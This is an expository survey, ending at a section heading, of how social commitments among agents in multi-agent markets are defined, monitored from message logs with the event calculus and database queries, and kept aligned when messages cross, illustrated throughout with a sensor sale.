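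Timing affects the two kinds of commitment differently. In the logic, being committed to "both" of two conditions means being committed to their holding at the same moment. A merchant who commits to shipping goods and to sending a warranty is therefore not necessarily committed to both in this sense, because the merchant might ship on Monday and send the warranty on Friday. Singh points out that this problem does not arise for conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the goods have been shipped". *Paid* and *delivered* are such conditions.

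If S truthfully tells B that it has ten sensors in stock, the discharge postulate oddly leaves S with no active dialectical commitment, because the claim already holds. But B may want S to back up the report even if it is true. Singh partly allows for this by letting the logic refer to what the parties have established within an argument, so S's commitment could last until S had made its case.

Kibble (2007), in *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, describes this duty more directly. He draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, whose account of reasoning and communication replaces beliefs with observable commitments, both practical ones and ones to propositions. An agent that asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it if challenged, and if it succeeds, the others must concede that it is entitled to the claim. For the stock report, this could be written as

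C(S, B, B challenges the report, S gives grounds for it)

This makes standing by a claim something that S must do. B can see whether S has answered the challenge, for example by sending a dated inventory, even when B cannot inspect the shelves. The agents would still need a standard for adequate grounds.

### Keeping something true

Some commitments are about maintaining a condition, rather than about a single result or a claim. Suppose S also undertakes to keep an online calibration service running for a year after B pays. S cannot discharge this commitment by having the service online on just one day. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith call this a maintenance commitment in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*. The debtor commits to the creditor that, if the antecedent holds, it will maintain a condition until a discharge condition holds. Here, the antecedent is B's payment,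 the maintained condition is that the service is online, and the discharge condition is that a year has passed.

Earlier researchers expressed commitments to maintain a condition as ordinary commitments with "always" in the consequent. Fornara and Colombetti's model works this way for a statement that must stay true throughout a period, such as a price guaranteed for a week. A single lapse makes the statement false and permanently violates the commitment. This is reasonable for a price guarantee, but not for a commitment to keep a lawn green, because a lawn that develops a brown patch should be watered.

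Telang and colleagues therefore add a "sustain" state to the life cycle. When the maintained condition fails, the commitment moves from "detached" to "sustain", and the debtor has to restore the condition. The commitment returns to "detached" once the debtor has done so. The debtor may also act to prevent a lapse. In the example, S satisfies the commitment when the year ends.

Their rule for violation is harder for an outside observer to apply. A maintenance commitment is violated when the condition has failed and the agent's beliefs imply that it will not be restored. The verdict therefore depends on S's beliefs, which B cannot observe, even though social semantics was meant to avoid such dependence. This causes no difficulty in their formal model, which assumes that debtor and creditor agree on the state of each commitment. Traders with opposing interests could instead set a time limit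 and count, for example, any outage longer than four hours as a violation.

### Must the creditor accept?

Fornara and Colombetti require the consent of the agent that would owe something, whereas Castelfranchi requires the creditor's consent. According to Singh (1999), Castelfranchi also requires that the creditor have the promised condition as a goal, that both parties know this, and that the creditor commit to accepting the commitment. Singh suspects that this leads to a regress, because if the creditor's acceptance is itself a commitment, it would need its own acceptance.

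He also gives the example of a professor who offers a student a research assistantship by letter. The professor is committed as soon as the letter is posted, although the student may decline the offer or claim it weeks later. If the letter is lost, the professor escapes the commitment, but only because nobody else knows of it. Anyone who found the letter could use it to prove that the commitment had existed.

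Someone who thinks commitments require acceptance could reply that the student's silence counts as consent. Singh answers that this leaves no way to tell a full commitment from one still awaiting acceptance, and that a proper account of the waiting stage would closely resemble his own conditional commitment.

Singh also holds that debtors can cancel at will, which seems to weaken his claim that an unanswered offer binds its maker. But S must still act to withdraw its offer. If S stays silent and B pays in time, S owes the sensors without having to consent again. If S withdraws first, the market's rules determine whether it may do so freely.

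The case for acceptance is stronger where threats are concerned. Suppose S writes to B, "If you complain about us to the market, we will stop supplying you." Read as a commitment, this is

C(S, B, B complains, S stops supplying B)

If B complains and S decides not to carry out its threat, the record shows that S has defaulted on a commitment to B, which is absurd. Singh suggests that B could release S, but the victim of a threat should not have to correct the record. Singh also points out that B can make a threat of its own and that a malicious agent could do the harm in any case, but neither point removes the false default.

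He also argues that requiring creditors to accept commitments would not prevent unwelcome ones. In his example, Alessia, the president of an organisation, commits to all the members that she will punish the treasurer if the treasurer embezzles funds. Bob accepts this along with everyone else and later becomes treasurer, which makes him the creditor of a commitment to punish him if he embezzles. The example shows that a creditor can come to dislike a commitment it accepted, but not that an agent should become the creditor of a threat it never accepted.

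Singh can express acceptance where it is wanted by putting one commitment inside another. Suppose that S wants to know whether B will buy before it ships anything, and is willing to deliver before B pays. S can offer

C(S, B, C(B, S, delivered, paid), delivered)

with new time limits for delivery and payment. The antecedent is now itself a commitment, by B, to pay if S delivers. When B replies "I accept", B creates this inner commitment, which detaches the outer one, and S must deliver. The delivery detaches B's commitment, and B must pay. In the original offer B had to trust S with its money, whereas here S has to trust B with the sensors.

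Torroni and colleagues' version of NetBill, a protocol for selling inexpensive digital goods such as journal articles, uses the same construction. A merchant who quotes a price commits to sending the goods if the customer commits to paying for them, and to sending a receipt once the customer pays. A customer who requests the goods commits to paying when they arrive. Because the messages have these meanings in any order, a customer can also start by requesting the goods, without first asking for a quote as the original protocol required.

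Nesting does not by itself deal with threats, because an agent that makes a threat has no reason to ask for the victim's consent. But the rules of a market determine what its messages mean, and they could add the creditor's acceptance to the antecedent of certain kinds of message. S's threat would then become

C(S, B, B accepts ∧ B complains, S stops supplying B)

B would never accept, so the commitment could never become detached, and S could not default on it by relenting. Sales offers could still bind S from the moment it sends them. This gives Castelfranchi most of what he wants within Singh's notation, provided the market can distinguish threats from offers. A message type or a standard form would make that easy, but in free text the same sentence may be a threat to one buyer and a welcome assurance to another.

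## How is a broken commitment worked out from a message log?

A program can find a broken commitment by reading the dated messages in order, applying the rules for what each message changes, and checking what a debtor still owes when a deadline passes. Suppose the log of the sensor sale has three undisputed entries: S makes its offer on day 1, B pays $500 on day 3, and the ten sensors reach B on day 7. The offer allowed three days from payment, so S broke its commitment when day 6 ended without a delivery. A person can see this breach immediately, but a market with thousands of open sales needs a procedure that gives the same answer whoever runs it.

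### The event calculus

Many researchers use the event calculus for this purpose. As Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012) recount in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed it in 1986 as a logic for describing how events change the state of the world. An event can start or stop a fact, and a fact persists until some event stops it. (The technical name for such a changeable fact is a fluent.) Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, use this central rule:

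HoldsAt(P, T) ← Initiates(E, P, T₁) ∧ T₁ < T ∧ ¬Clipped(T₁, P, T)

Fact P holds at time T if some event E started it at an earlier time T₁ and nothing has stopped it since. A second rule defines "clipped", which means that an event stopped the fact in between:

Clipped(T₁, P, T) ← Terminates(E, P, T₂) ∧ T₁ < T₂ ∧ T₂ < T

Once B has paid, the program therefore treats the payment as made on every later day, without a new entry for each day. An event's effect can also depend on which facts already hold. For instance, pressing a light switch makes "the light is on" true if the light is off, and false if it is on.

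Here, ¬ means that the program found no stopping event in the log. The program then concludes that nothing stopped the fact, so it assumes that any event missing from the log did not happen. This is harmless when the log is complete, but the parties to a real sale may have seen different messages, as the next section discusses.

### Rules for the sensor sale

The program needs one rule for each change of state. If D is the day of payment plus three, the rules that matter for this log are:

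Initiates(offer, conditional, T) ← Happens(offer, T)

Initiates(payment, detached, T) ← Happens(payment, T) ∧ HoldsAt(conditional, T) ∧ T ≤ 5

Initiates(arrival, discharged, T) ← Happens(arrival, T) ∧ HoldsAt(detached, T) ∧ T ≤ D

Initiates(E, violated, T) ← Happens(E, T) ∧ HoldsAt(detached, T) ∧ T > D

T ≤ 5 means no later than the end of day 5. Each of the last three rules has a matching rule that uses "Terminates" to end the previous state, so a payment ends the "conditional" state as it starts the "detached" state. A full set of rules would also cover expiry, cancellation, release, and delivery before payment.

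Chesani and colleagues divide such rules into two layers. The life cycle of a commitment is the same in every application, so they write those rules once. Each market then needs only its own rules for which events count as an offer, a payment or an arrival, and what deadlines apply. The deadline D does not exist until B pays, when the program calculates it from the payment date. They argue that most earlier systems could not calculate a deadline this way because they represented "delivered by the deadline" as a single statement with no date or amount inside it.

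The rules must also specify whose payment counts. In *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2024), a commitment becomes detached only if the creditor brings about the antecedent, so a payment by B's parent company would not oblige S to deliver. Chesani and colleagues let the designer decide. In their main example, a customer named John owes a car rental agency $500, and the commitment is discharged when his secretary, Marge, pays for him.

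### Running the log

The table shows what the program records. One entry is an alarm that the program itself sets for the first moment after the deadline, not a message from either party.

| Time | Event | What the event changes | State of S's commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | S sends the offer | Starts "conditional" | Conditional |
| Day 3 | B pays $500 | Stops "conditional", starts "detached" and sets D to the end of day 6 | Detached |
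| Days 4 to 6 | None | Nothing | Detached |
| Start of day 7 | The alarm goes off | Stops "detached" and starts "violated" | Violated |
| Later on day 7 | The sensors reach B | Puts the arrival on record | Violated |

To find out whether S owed the sensors on day 5, the program looks for an earlier event that started "detached" and finds the payment on day 3. It then looks for an event between those days that stopped "detached" and finds none, so the answer is yes. For the afternoon of day 7, the answer is no, because the alarm has stopped "detached" and started "violated".

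The alarm matters because the rule for violation applies only when an event occurs. Without the alarm, the first event after the deadline would be the late delivery, and the program would not record the violation until the sensors arrived. If S never sent them and no other message came in, the program would keep listing the commitment as detached. Chesani and colleagues recommend either an alarm like this one or another way of keeping the program updated on the time.

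The late delivery does not discharge the commitment, because discharge requires the sensors to arrive by D while the commitment is still detached. Neither condition holds on the afternoon of day 7. B now has its sensors, but S is still recorded as having delivered late. S cannot avoid this by cancelling on day 7, since Chesani and colleagues allow cancellation only up to the deadline. The same limit applies to release, so forgiving S afterwards would not change the verdict.

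A late delivery can also create a new debt. In the car rental, John reports a breakdown on day 13, and the agency has until day 15 to replace the car but does so on day 18. The contract sets a penalty of $20 per day of delay, so the replacement creates a commitment for the agency to pay John $60, which it does on day 30. Under the same rule, S would owe B $20 for delivering one day late.

This refund rule applies only if the commitment is already violated when the late delivery occurs, so in the sensor sale it depends on the alarm to trigger the violation first. Under the central rule, a fact holds only after the event that starts it. If the delivery itself triggered the violation, the commitment would not count as violated when the delivery occurred, and B would get no refund.

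The computation does not refer to S's reasons for being late. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, make this a general requirement. An agent may derive social events, such as the creation or violation of a commitment, only from messages it has sent or received and from other events derived in the same way. In their design, each agent has its own component for doing this, called a "meaning computer".

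### Commitment machines

Agents can use the same rules to decide what to do next. Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh developed this idea as the commitment machine, which describes a protocol by the commitments that each message creates or ends. Their paper *Commitment Machines* contrasts this with describing only the order of the messages.

Their main example is NetBill, the protocol for selling digital goods from the previous section. In its original form, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods encrypted, so the customer cannot use them yet. The customer then sends an electronic payment order. Once NetBill's server has arranged the transfer, the merchant sends a receipt with the decryption key.

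A finite-state machine for NetBill would allow messages in only one order. A merchant who sent an unsolicited quote would break the protocol, although nobody would be worse off. Torroni and colleagues write the original protocol as ten constraints, seven of which make a message depend on earlier ones. One of these seven requires a price request before any quote, and deleting it would allow merchants to advertise.

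Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, write the NetBill protocol in the event calculus, leaving out the banking steps. Suppose a merchant sends the goods without being asked, as a software company might with a trial version. This commits the merchant to sending a receipt if the customer pays. Once the customer pays, the commitment becomes unconditional, and the merchant discharges it by sending the receipt. The sale takes three messages, and neither party has departed from the protocol.

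Yolum and Singh call a run complete when no unconditional commitment remains open. If the customer ignores the trial software, the run is complete after one message, because the customer never promised to pay for it. If the merchant stops after receiving the payment, the run is incomplete, and the open commitment shows that the merchant is the debtor. A finite-state machine could show that the run stopped before its final state, but its labels alone would not show who owed what to whom.

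Some messages take effect only under certain conditions, which limits the order in which agents can act. In Yolum and Singh's rules, a payment order counts as payment only after the merchant has delivered the goods. Within such limits, an agent can use a planning program to find a sequence of actions that leads to the outcome it wants. Yolum and Singh's planner found two ways to reach a state in which the merchant has sent the software and the customer owes the price. In one, the merchant sends a quote, the customer accepts, and the merchant sends the software, while the other leaves out the quote.

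An agent that cannot reason in logic can still take part if a designer compiles the commitment machine into a finite-state machine for it. The compiled version includes the alternative routes, some of which a designer might miss when drawing the states by hand.

The 2002 rules, however, have no deadlines, so a commitment ends whenever its consequent comes true. Under these rules, the sensor log would show an incomplete run on day 6 and a complete one on day 7, but not that S was late. Yolum and Singh treat incomplete runs as evidence of non-compliance but do not investigate compliance in the paper. Their commitment machine lets agents choose how to complete a sale, but B would also need the deadline rules to prove a breach.

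### Updating the record as events arrive

A monitor that watches a market must update its answers as new messages arrive. *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2009) presents a procedure for this. The reactive event calculus adds each new event to its record, and Chesani and colleagues claim that its answers are provably sound and irrevocable. "Irrevocable" means that later events cannot change what the monitor has already reported about the past.

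The 2012 paper adds conditional commitments and a fuller treatment of data and deadlines, and it tests a version of the program on the car rental. Two hundred customers generated 6,000 events under a contract of 15 clauses. On a laptop with a 2 GHz processor, the program processed all the events in under five minutes, and the slowest took 294 milliseconds. Making the contract 5, 10 or 50 times longer had no significant effect.

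Adding cars to the agency's fleet did slow the program down:

| Cars | Total time for 6,000 events | Slowest single event |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 277 seconds | 294 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 367 seconds | 310 milliseconds |
| 5,000 | 920 seconds | 653 milliseconds |
| 20,000 | 3,467 seconds | 2,488 milliseconds |

The slowest event took only about eight times as long to process with a hundred times as many cars. The length of the log is a more serious problem because the program never discards an event, so each new one takes longer to process than the last. Chesani and colleagues suggest a "statute of limitations" that would let the program forget old events, but they had not tried it.

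The tests show that monitoring was practical for a business of this size on an ordinary laptop of the time, but not that it would work for a marketplace with millions of messages a day. Chesani and colleagues describe the tests as far from exhaustive. They also found no existing benchmark for monitoring commitments, so they could not compare their program with others. They wrote that commitments were popular in research but that nobody had yet used them in concrete applications, partly because tools like theirs did not exist.

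### Commitments as database queries

Businesses already keep their offers, payments and deliveries in databases. Chopra and Singh take advantage of this in Cupid, which turns the specification of a commitment into queries on such a database. Each type of event has its own table, and each event is a row with a date. The sensor sale could look like this:

```
commitment SensorSale S to B
create Offer
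detach Payment [ , Offer + 5]
  where amount >= 500
discharge Delivery [ , Payment + 4]
```

The square brackets contain the earliest and latest times for an event. Cupid requires the event to happen before the second limit. If the offer is on day 1, "Offer + 5" allows payment up to the end of day 5. If payment is on day 3, "Payment + 4" allows delivery up to the end of day 6.

To find violations, the database selects every offer with a matching on-time payment and removes those with a matching on-time delivery. Cupid dates a missing delivery to the moment its deadline passed. A query on day 20 would therefore still date S's violation to the end of day 6, even if nothing had happened in between, so the system doesn't need an alarm to mark the deadline.

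Matching each delivery to its commitment is the difficult part. Suppose S makes B two identical offers, numbered 17 and 18, and B pays for both on day 3. Ten sensors arrive on day 5. If the log records only that *delivered* is true, the one delivery discharges both commitments, and B has paid $1,000 for ten sensors. If each payment and delivery carries its offer number, the database can show that S has kept the commitment under offer 17 and, after day 6, violated the one under offer 18. Yolum and Singh add a transaction number to every fact in their NetBill program for the same reason.

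Chopra and Singh show that a specification can easily go wrong without data linking payments and deliveries to offers. The rule "For every price and every item, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item" obliges the merchant to deliver its entire stock to anyone who pays for anything. If the rule instead requires delivery of *some* item, the merchant can take payment for a sensor and send a pencil. The offer has to connect a particular price to a particular item, and the payment and delivery have to refer to that offer.

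The number that a delivery refers to also affects what the parties owe. If each delivery refers to a payment, a single standing offer can create a new debt with each payment. But S then cannot deliver before B pays, because the payment number does not exist yet. If the delivery refers to the offer, S can send the sensors before B pays, and one offer leads to one sale.

Chopra and Singh take these identifiers from the messages instead of giving each commitment a serial number. With serial numbers, a commitment to do two things would appear unrelated to separate commitments to do each of them. They also prove that every Cupid query is safe.

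Chopra and Singh's later system, *Custard* (2016), applies the database approach to norms more generally. Its compiler generates the queries in SQL, the standard database language. According to the abstract on CPS-VO, a research archive, writing these queries by hand is tedious and error-prone even for simple norms. With *Custard*, a company that already stores its orders in a database could check commitments without a separate reasoning system, if its tables had the right identifiers.

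### Monitoring a run and checking a protocol

A monitor examines one run, finished or still under way. It needs the messages but not the agents' code. Model checking examines a protocol before anyone uses it, by exploring every state the protocol allows. A designer can use it to find out whether the parties might get stuck, or whether they can always discharge the commitments the protocol lets them create.

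The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. Chesani and colleagues cite tests by El-Menshawy and colleagues, who checked NetBill with standard model-checking software. With 10 agents, the model had 11,545 states and took one second to check; with 20, it had over 400 million states and took about 18 minutes. El-Menshawy and colleagues reported no results for larger groups, and the properties they checked did not involve dates or durations.

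The model checker proves general properties, while the monitor checks messages as they arrive, so these figures do not make the monitor a faster substitute. Eighteen minutes is acceptable for a check that a designer performs once, but a monitor must keep up with the messages. Chesani and colleagues acknowledge that general properties are very hard to prove in their own language, which can describe data and deadlines.

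Torroni and colleagues, for example, use an automatic proof to show in advance that if the parties respect the NetBill protocol, the merchant receives payment for some goods if and only if the customer receives those goods and the key. A merchant who takes the money and withholds the key breaks the protocol, and only someone watching the actual messages could find this out.

### Missing deadlines and vague conditions

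If a commitment has no deadline, as in Singh's example of the buyer who never pays, a log can show only that the debt is outstanding. Chesani and colleagues therefore never classify such a commitment as violated, although their program can record that the debtor has discharged it.

Researchers who monitor programs with temporal logic have the same problem with a requirement that someone eventually pay, because a missing payment could still come. The monitor can report a third truth value, "unknown", until the payment comes. It can also judge only the events so far and report a violation, which a later payment would reverse. Meanwhile the creditor has either no verdict or one it cannot rely on, so the rules of a market would do better to set a deadline when an offer has none.

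A deadline can also fail to arrive. Suppose S commits to delivering within three days of receiving new stock from its wholesaler. If the stock never comes, the three days never begin, and Cupid would not report a violation however long B waited. Chopra and Singh give restrictions on how designers may write a commitment, which ensure that any violation shows up after a finite time. A buyer could get the same protection by insisting on a fixed final date.

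Simultaneous events cause a different problem. If S cancels its commitment at the instant the sensors arrive, the rules could support either outcome. Chesani and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no two events coincide. Other researchers specify which operation takes priority, but the right priority may vary between markets.

A program cannot check a vague condition until someone makes it precise. If the offer is that S will deliver "promptly" or that the sensors will be "of good quality", no rule connects these words to an event in the log. Even an ordinary gap in a description can allow several answers. Chesani and colleagues imagine a husband who has promised his wife to get some food for dinner. He buys pizza, remembers that she dislikes it, and then buys chicken. Under their logic, he may have kept his promise with the pizza or with the chicken, or the promise may have been about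 some other food and he has not kept it yet. Agents that write in free text will often leave such gaps, a problem covered in a later section.

One remedy is to settle the matter by message. A market's rules could count the sensors as good quality if an inspector certifies them, or if B does not complain within two days. The program can then compute the result, but whoever sends or withholds the message now makes the judgment. In the car rental, the agency guarantees that the car will work, and the program treats it as working until the customer reports a breakdown. The report alone obliges the agency to pay $200, so a dishonest customer could collect the money for a car that works.

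Even *arrived* in the sensor sale requires such a decision. S has a dispatch note, the courier has a scan at B's door, and B can send a receipt. The market must choose which of these records makes *arrived* true, and the choice affects the verdict only when the records conflict.

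## What happens when the parties have seen different messages?

Two agents can apply the same rules correctly and still disagree about who owes what, because each reasons only from the messages it has sent or received. The program in the previous section read a single undisputed log. In an open system, S and B each keep their own log, and Chopra and colleagues note in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that there is no global state that could settle the disagreement.

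### A withdrawal and a payment cross

Suppose S withdraws its offer at 11:55 on day 4. B does not know this and sends its $500 at noon. Both messages arrive a few minutes later. The two logs now contain the same three messages in different orders:

| | S's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| First | Offer | Offer |
| Second | Withdrawal | Payment |
| Third | Payment | Withdrawal |
| Conclusion | The offer had ended before the payment, so S owes nothing | The payment came before the withdrawal, so S owes the sensors by day 7 |

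If no sensors arrive by the end of day 7, B's program reports a violation and S's program does not, even though both programs work correctly and nobody has lied.

In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2009) analyse the same situation with a bookseller and a customer. They call a system aligned if, whenever a creditor infers a commitment from its own observations, the debtor infers it too. The creditor need not infer every commitment that the debtor infers. If S believes it owes B sensors that B no longer expects, S may waste a shipment but will not disappoint B. Alignment can also fail because the parties give the same message different meanings, as the next section discusses.

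Chopra and Singh test for alignment only when no message is in transit. At one minute past noon, S and B are bound to disagree, since neither has heard from the other. Their disagreement is a problem because it persists after both messages have arrived.

Other messages can cross with the same result. If S hears nothing from B and repeats its offer while B's rejection is on its way, S receives the rejection last and B receives the offer last, so only B thinks the offer is open. With more than two parties, a reply can reach one of them before the message it answers, as sometimes happens with group emails.

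Agents can also disagree because one has seen something the other has not. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, Alice commits to meeting Bob at a lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees a clear sky and concludes that the commitment is now unconditional, but Alice may be in a basement and not know that the sky is clear.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make offers irrevocable until they expire. This would prevent the crossing, but S would bear the risk of a change in price until day 5.

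Another approach is to require acknowledgements, so that a change takes effect only after the other party has confirmed it. Both parties would then log the changes in the same order. Chopra and Singh reject this because a debtor would need the creditor's approval to cancel or discharge a commitment. For example, B could keep S's offer open by not acknowledging S's cancellation.

Their 2009 method lets agents send messages without waiting but changes how they interpret the messages they receive. Repeating an offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. For example, twenty sensors for $500 is a stronger commitment than ten for $500. Cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes all weaker ones. If a rejection arrives before its offer, it is treated as if the offer had arrived first, so the offer has no effect when it does arrive. With these rules, S and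 B agree that a rejected offer is closed even if the rejection crossed a repetition of the offer. To offer the same deal again, S must give the new offer a different number.

The method also requires agents to pass on what they learn. A creditor must tell the debtor when the antecedent becomes true, and a debtor must tell the creditor when the consequent does. In the sensor sale, S learns of B's payment by receiving it. If W has also taken on the delivery, B must tell W about the payment too. Bob and Alice could not agree about the meeting without such a notification, though some researchers consider these notifications unnecessary overhead.

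The market must decide in advance which message has priority when S's withdrawal and B's payment cross in transit. If the payment has priority, S must respond by creating the commitment again, this time unconditionally. If the withdrawal has priority, B must respond by releasing S. Either way, the parties agree after one more message.

Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer one rule over the other, but the consequences are quite different. If the withdrawal has priority, B has paid $500 and has no claim to the sensors. The market could protect B with a refund commitment of the kind described earlier:

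C(S, B, withdrawn ∧ paid, refunded)

The antecedent holds whichever message came first, so both logs lead to the same conclusion about the refund.

Either rule can also be abused. B could read the withdrawal and then pay anyway, or S could take the money and then withdraw. Chopra and Singh leave this aside as a question of trust.

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, revise the 2009 method, which requires messages between any two agents to arrive in the order they were sent. The 2009 method guarantees alignment only when no message is in transit, which may never happen in a busy system. It also lets unrelated sales interfere with each other. To settle a dispute over one cancelled order, a buyer might have to release the seller from every other order it has paid for.

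In the revised method, each commitment belongs to a numbered transaction. A cancellation or release permanently removes every commitment in that transaction and does not affect other transactions. If every message eventually arrives, in any order, and the agents send the required notifications, they reach alignment on each commitment separately. The revised method is somewhat less flexible, because the parties cannot cancel only part of a transaction, or add commitments to it after one of its conditions has become true.

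The 2015 method no longer needs a priority rule, but only because cancellation always takes precedence. When S's withdrawal reaches B, it removes even the commitment that B has already paid for. S and B are then aligned, since both infer that S has no active commitment. They would also be aligned if S had deliberately waited for B's payment before withdrawing.

Alignment therefore does not settle whether S is at fault. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, count a commitment as violated if the debtor cancels it after it is detached. By that standard, S committed a violation according to B's log but withdrew an unpaid offer according to its own. To judge S fairly, the market needs to know whether the messages really crossed.

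### What one agent can establish from its own log

The times on the messages may not show whether S withdrew before B paid. S's clock could be ten minutes slow, in which case S withdrew after B paid. Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* instead uses vector clocks, which count events.

In the sensor sale, a vector clock is a pair of numbers, the first for S's events and the second for B's. Each agent starts at [0, 0] and adds one to its own number whenever it sends or receives a message. It attaches the current pair to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises any number that is lower than the matching one on the message to that value before adding one to its own. One pair is later than another if at least one of its numbers is higher and neither is lower.

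S's offer therefore has the timestamp [1, 0], and B's clock shows [1, 1] after receiving it. What follows depends on who knew what:

| What happened | Withdrawal | Payment | Which is later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messages crossed | [2, 0] | [1, 2] | Neither |
| B paid after receiving the withdrawal | [2, 0] | [2, 3] | The payment |
| S withdrew after receiving the payment | [3, 2] | [1, 2] | The withdrawal |

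With these timestamps, a market could give payments priority only when the messages crossed, and reject a payment from a buyer who already knew about the withdrawal. But this works only if agents timestamp their messages honestly, as Venkatraman and Singh assume. Otherwise, B could read the withdrawal, leave its clock unchanged, and send its payment with the timestamp [1, 2].

They use the clocks to build a model of a run from one agent's observations and check it against a protocol written in temporal logic. Their main result is that an agent can judge compliance from its own log if it has seen all the relevant commitments.

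To make this possible, they specify who must receive each message. The creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the one that ends it. If S delegates its delivery to W, S must therefore tell both B and W. If B assigns its claim to D while S's notice of delivery is on its way to B, B must forward the notice to D.

Some participants still see too few messages to tell whether another party broke a commitment. Venkatraman and Singh's main example is a fish market where an auctioneer calls out a price and sells the fish if exactly one bidder says yes. If several do, the auctioneer is released from the offer and raises the price. A bidder who says yes and gets no fish can't tell whether the auctioneer cheated or someone else also said yes. The auctioneer can immediately detect a bidder who backs out of a winning bid, because it is the creditor of that bid.

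The bidders can overcome this disadvantage by pooling their logs. If the combined logs contain all the relevant commitments, the bidders can draw the same conclusions about compliance as they could from a complete log. In a traditional fish market, everyone shouts, so anyone within earshot already has a complete log.

### Events that only some parties can see

Pooling logs does not help if none of them records the decisive event. Baldoni and colleagues compare buying goods at a shop counter with having them delivered. At the counter, the shopkeeper and customer both see the money and the goods change hands. With home delivery, the courier and customer see the goods arrive, but the shopkeeper does not, so it cannot tell whether its commitment has been discharged.

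A context is defined by its participants and the events they can observe. A protocol is strictly verifiable in a context if the participants can observe every event that would detach or discharge one of its commitments. This condition often fails when a designer combines protocols. For example, a shopkeeper and a customer may be able to verify a sale, and a courier and the customer may be able to verify the delivery, but the combined protocol includes a delivery that the shopkeeper cannot see.

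Baldoni and colleagues' remedy is to add a message in which someone who saw the event vouches for it. Suppose S uses a courier, K. When K reports the delivery, it makes a dialectical commitment to S:

C(K, S, true, delivered)

The participants agree to treat such a claim from a trusted party as if they had seen the event themselves. The protocol is then weakly verifiable. Baldoni and colleagues give an algorithm that adds such a message for every relevant event that only some participants can see.

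This settles who attests that the sensors arrived, and it makes K liable if the report is false. But suppose K reports a delivery and B has received nothing. Taken literally, the rule lets K's false report discharge S's commitment to B, while K is answerable only to S, so B would have no claim on either. A market that adopts the rule should therefore let B dispute the report, or make B a creditor of K's commitment as well. K's report would then be evidence of delivery that B could try to rebut.

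### Protocols that specify who must know what

A designer can prevent some disagreements by controlling what an agent must know before it sends a message. BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Singh introduced in 2011, does this by describing each message in terms of the information it contains. For each item, the protocol specifies whether the sender must already know it, must not know it yet, or determines it by sending the message. A version of the sensor sale could have these rules:

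| Message | Sender must know | Sender must not yet know | Sender determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, S to B | | | Offer number, item, price |
| Payment, B to S | Offer number, price | Withdrawal notice | Payment reference |
| Withdrawal, S to B | Offer number | Payment reference | Withdrawal notice |
| Delivery, S to B | Offer number, item | | Delivery reference |

B cannot pay before the offer arrives, because it does not yet have the number or the price. The rules also forbid both kinds of abuse shown in the vector clock table. B must not pay once it knows of the withdrawal, and S must not withdraw once it has the payment.

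Each agent can check these rules against its own log. In their 2019 comparison of protocol languages, Chopra and colleagues require this of every protocol. They also require that receiving a message always be correct if the sender was entitled to send it. The agents then do not need the network to deliver messages in a particular order.

The rules still allow the crossing, because at 11:55 S has not received payment and at noon B has not received the withdrawal notice. A designer might try to prevent this by having both messages set a single item, the outcome of the offer. BSPL allows an item only one value in each transaction, and S and B could each supply a different one without knowing about the other's. The protocol is therefore unsafe, which the designer can discover before anyone uses it.

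The designer can make the protocol safe by letting one agent decide whether the sale goes ahead. If B decides, S loses the freedom to withdraw, because it can only ask and B may pay instead. If S decides, B sends an order without payment and has to wait for S to confirm before paying. A protocol language does not remove this problem, but it can force the designer to decide which agent is put at a disadvantage.

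Chopra and colleagues compare BSPL with four other languages. HAPN assumes that sender and receiver act together when they exchange a message, and Scribble assumes that messages between each pair of agents arrive in order. BSPL needs neither assumption. They conclude that several of the languages fall short of what decentralised systems require. Singh designed BSPL and also helped write the comparison and choose its criteria, but others can easily check what each language assumes about the network.

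BSPL specifies who may send which message but not what anyone owes as a result. King, Günay and colleagues connect the two with Tosca, which automatically generates an information protocol from a specification of commitments. Their main result is that the generated protocols support alignment. A designer can therefore specify what S and B should owe each other and have Tosca generate the protocol for exchanging the required information. Azorus (2025) also places commitments on top of information protocols.

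### An outside monitor with an incomplete log

A market operator or auditor may see only some of the messages. A monitor based on the event calculus treats unrecorded events as never having happened, so a gap in its record can hide a real violation or create a false one. In the first two rows of the table, B paid and S never delivered.

| Missing from the monitor's log | What the monitor reports | What happened |
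|---|---|---|
| The offer | S owed nothing | S violated its commitment |
| The payment | The offer expired | S violated its commitment |
| The delivery | S violated its commitment | S delivered on time |
| B's release of S | S violated its commitment | B had let S off |

An incomplete log can still support some conclusions. A reliable record that the sensors for offer 17 arrived on time shows that S did not deliver late under that offer, even if other records are missing. Proving a violation is harder, because the monitor must rule out a delivery or release that it did not see. It can do so if it knows that a particular kind of record is complete, for example because a depot scans every delivery in the market. Otherwise it should report only that it has no record of delivery, and give S a chance to produce one.

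Messages outside the official channel cause the same problem. If B releases S by telephone, the monitor will still report a violation. The market could rule that a release counts only if B sends it through the market's own system. That rule would make the log complete by definition, but S would be in default if it relied on the telephone call.

A market could also route every message through a central server, which would put S's withdrawal and B's payment in a single order. If the withdrawal reached the server first, the server could return B's money. Venkatraman and Singh avoid such a server because it would sacrifice many of the advantages of a distributed system. Everyone would depend on one operator, who could read all the messages or favour one side. This may be acceptable for a single marketplace that already handles its members' payments, but companies that trade without a common platform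 may have no operator they all trust.

### Forged and denied messages

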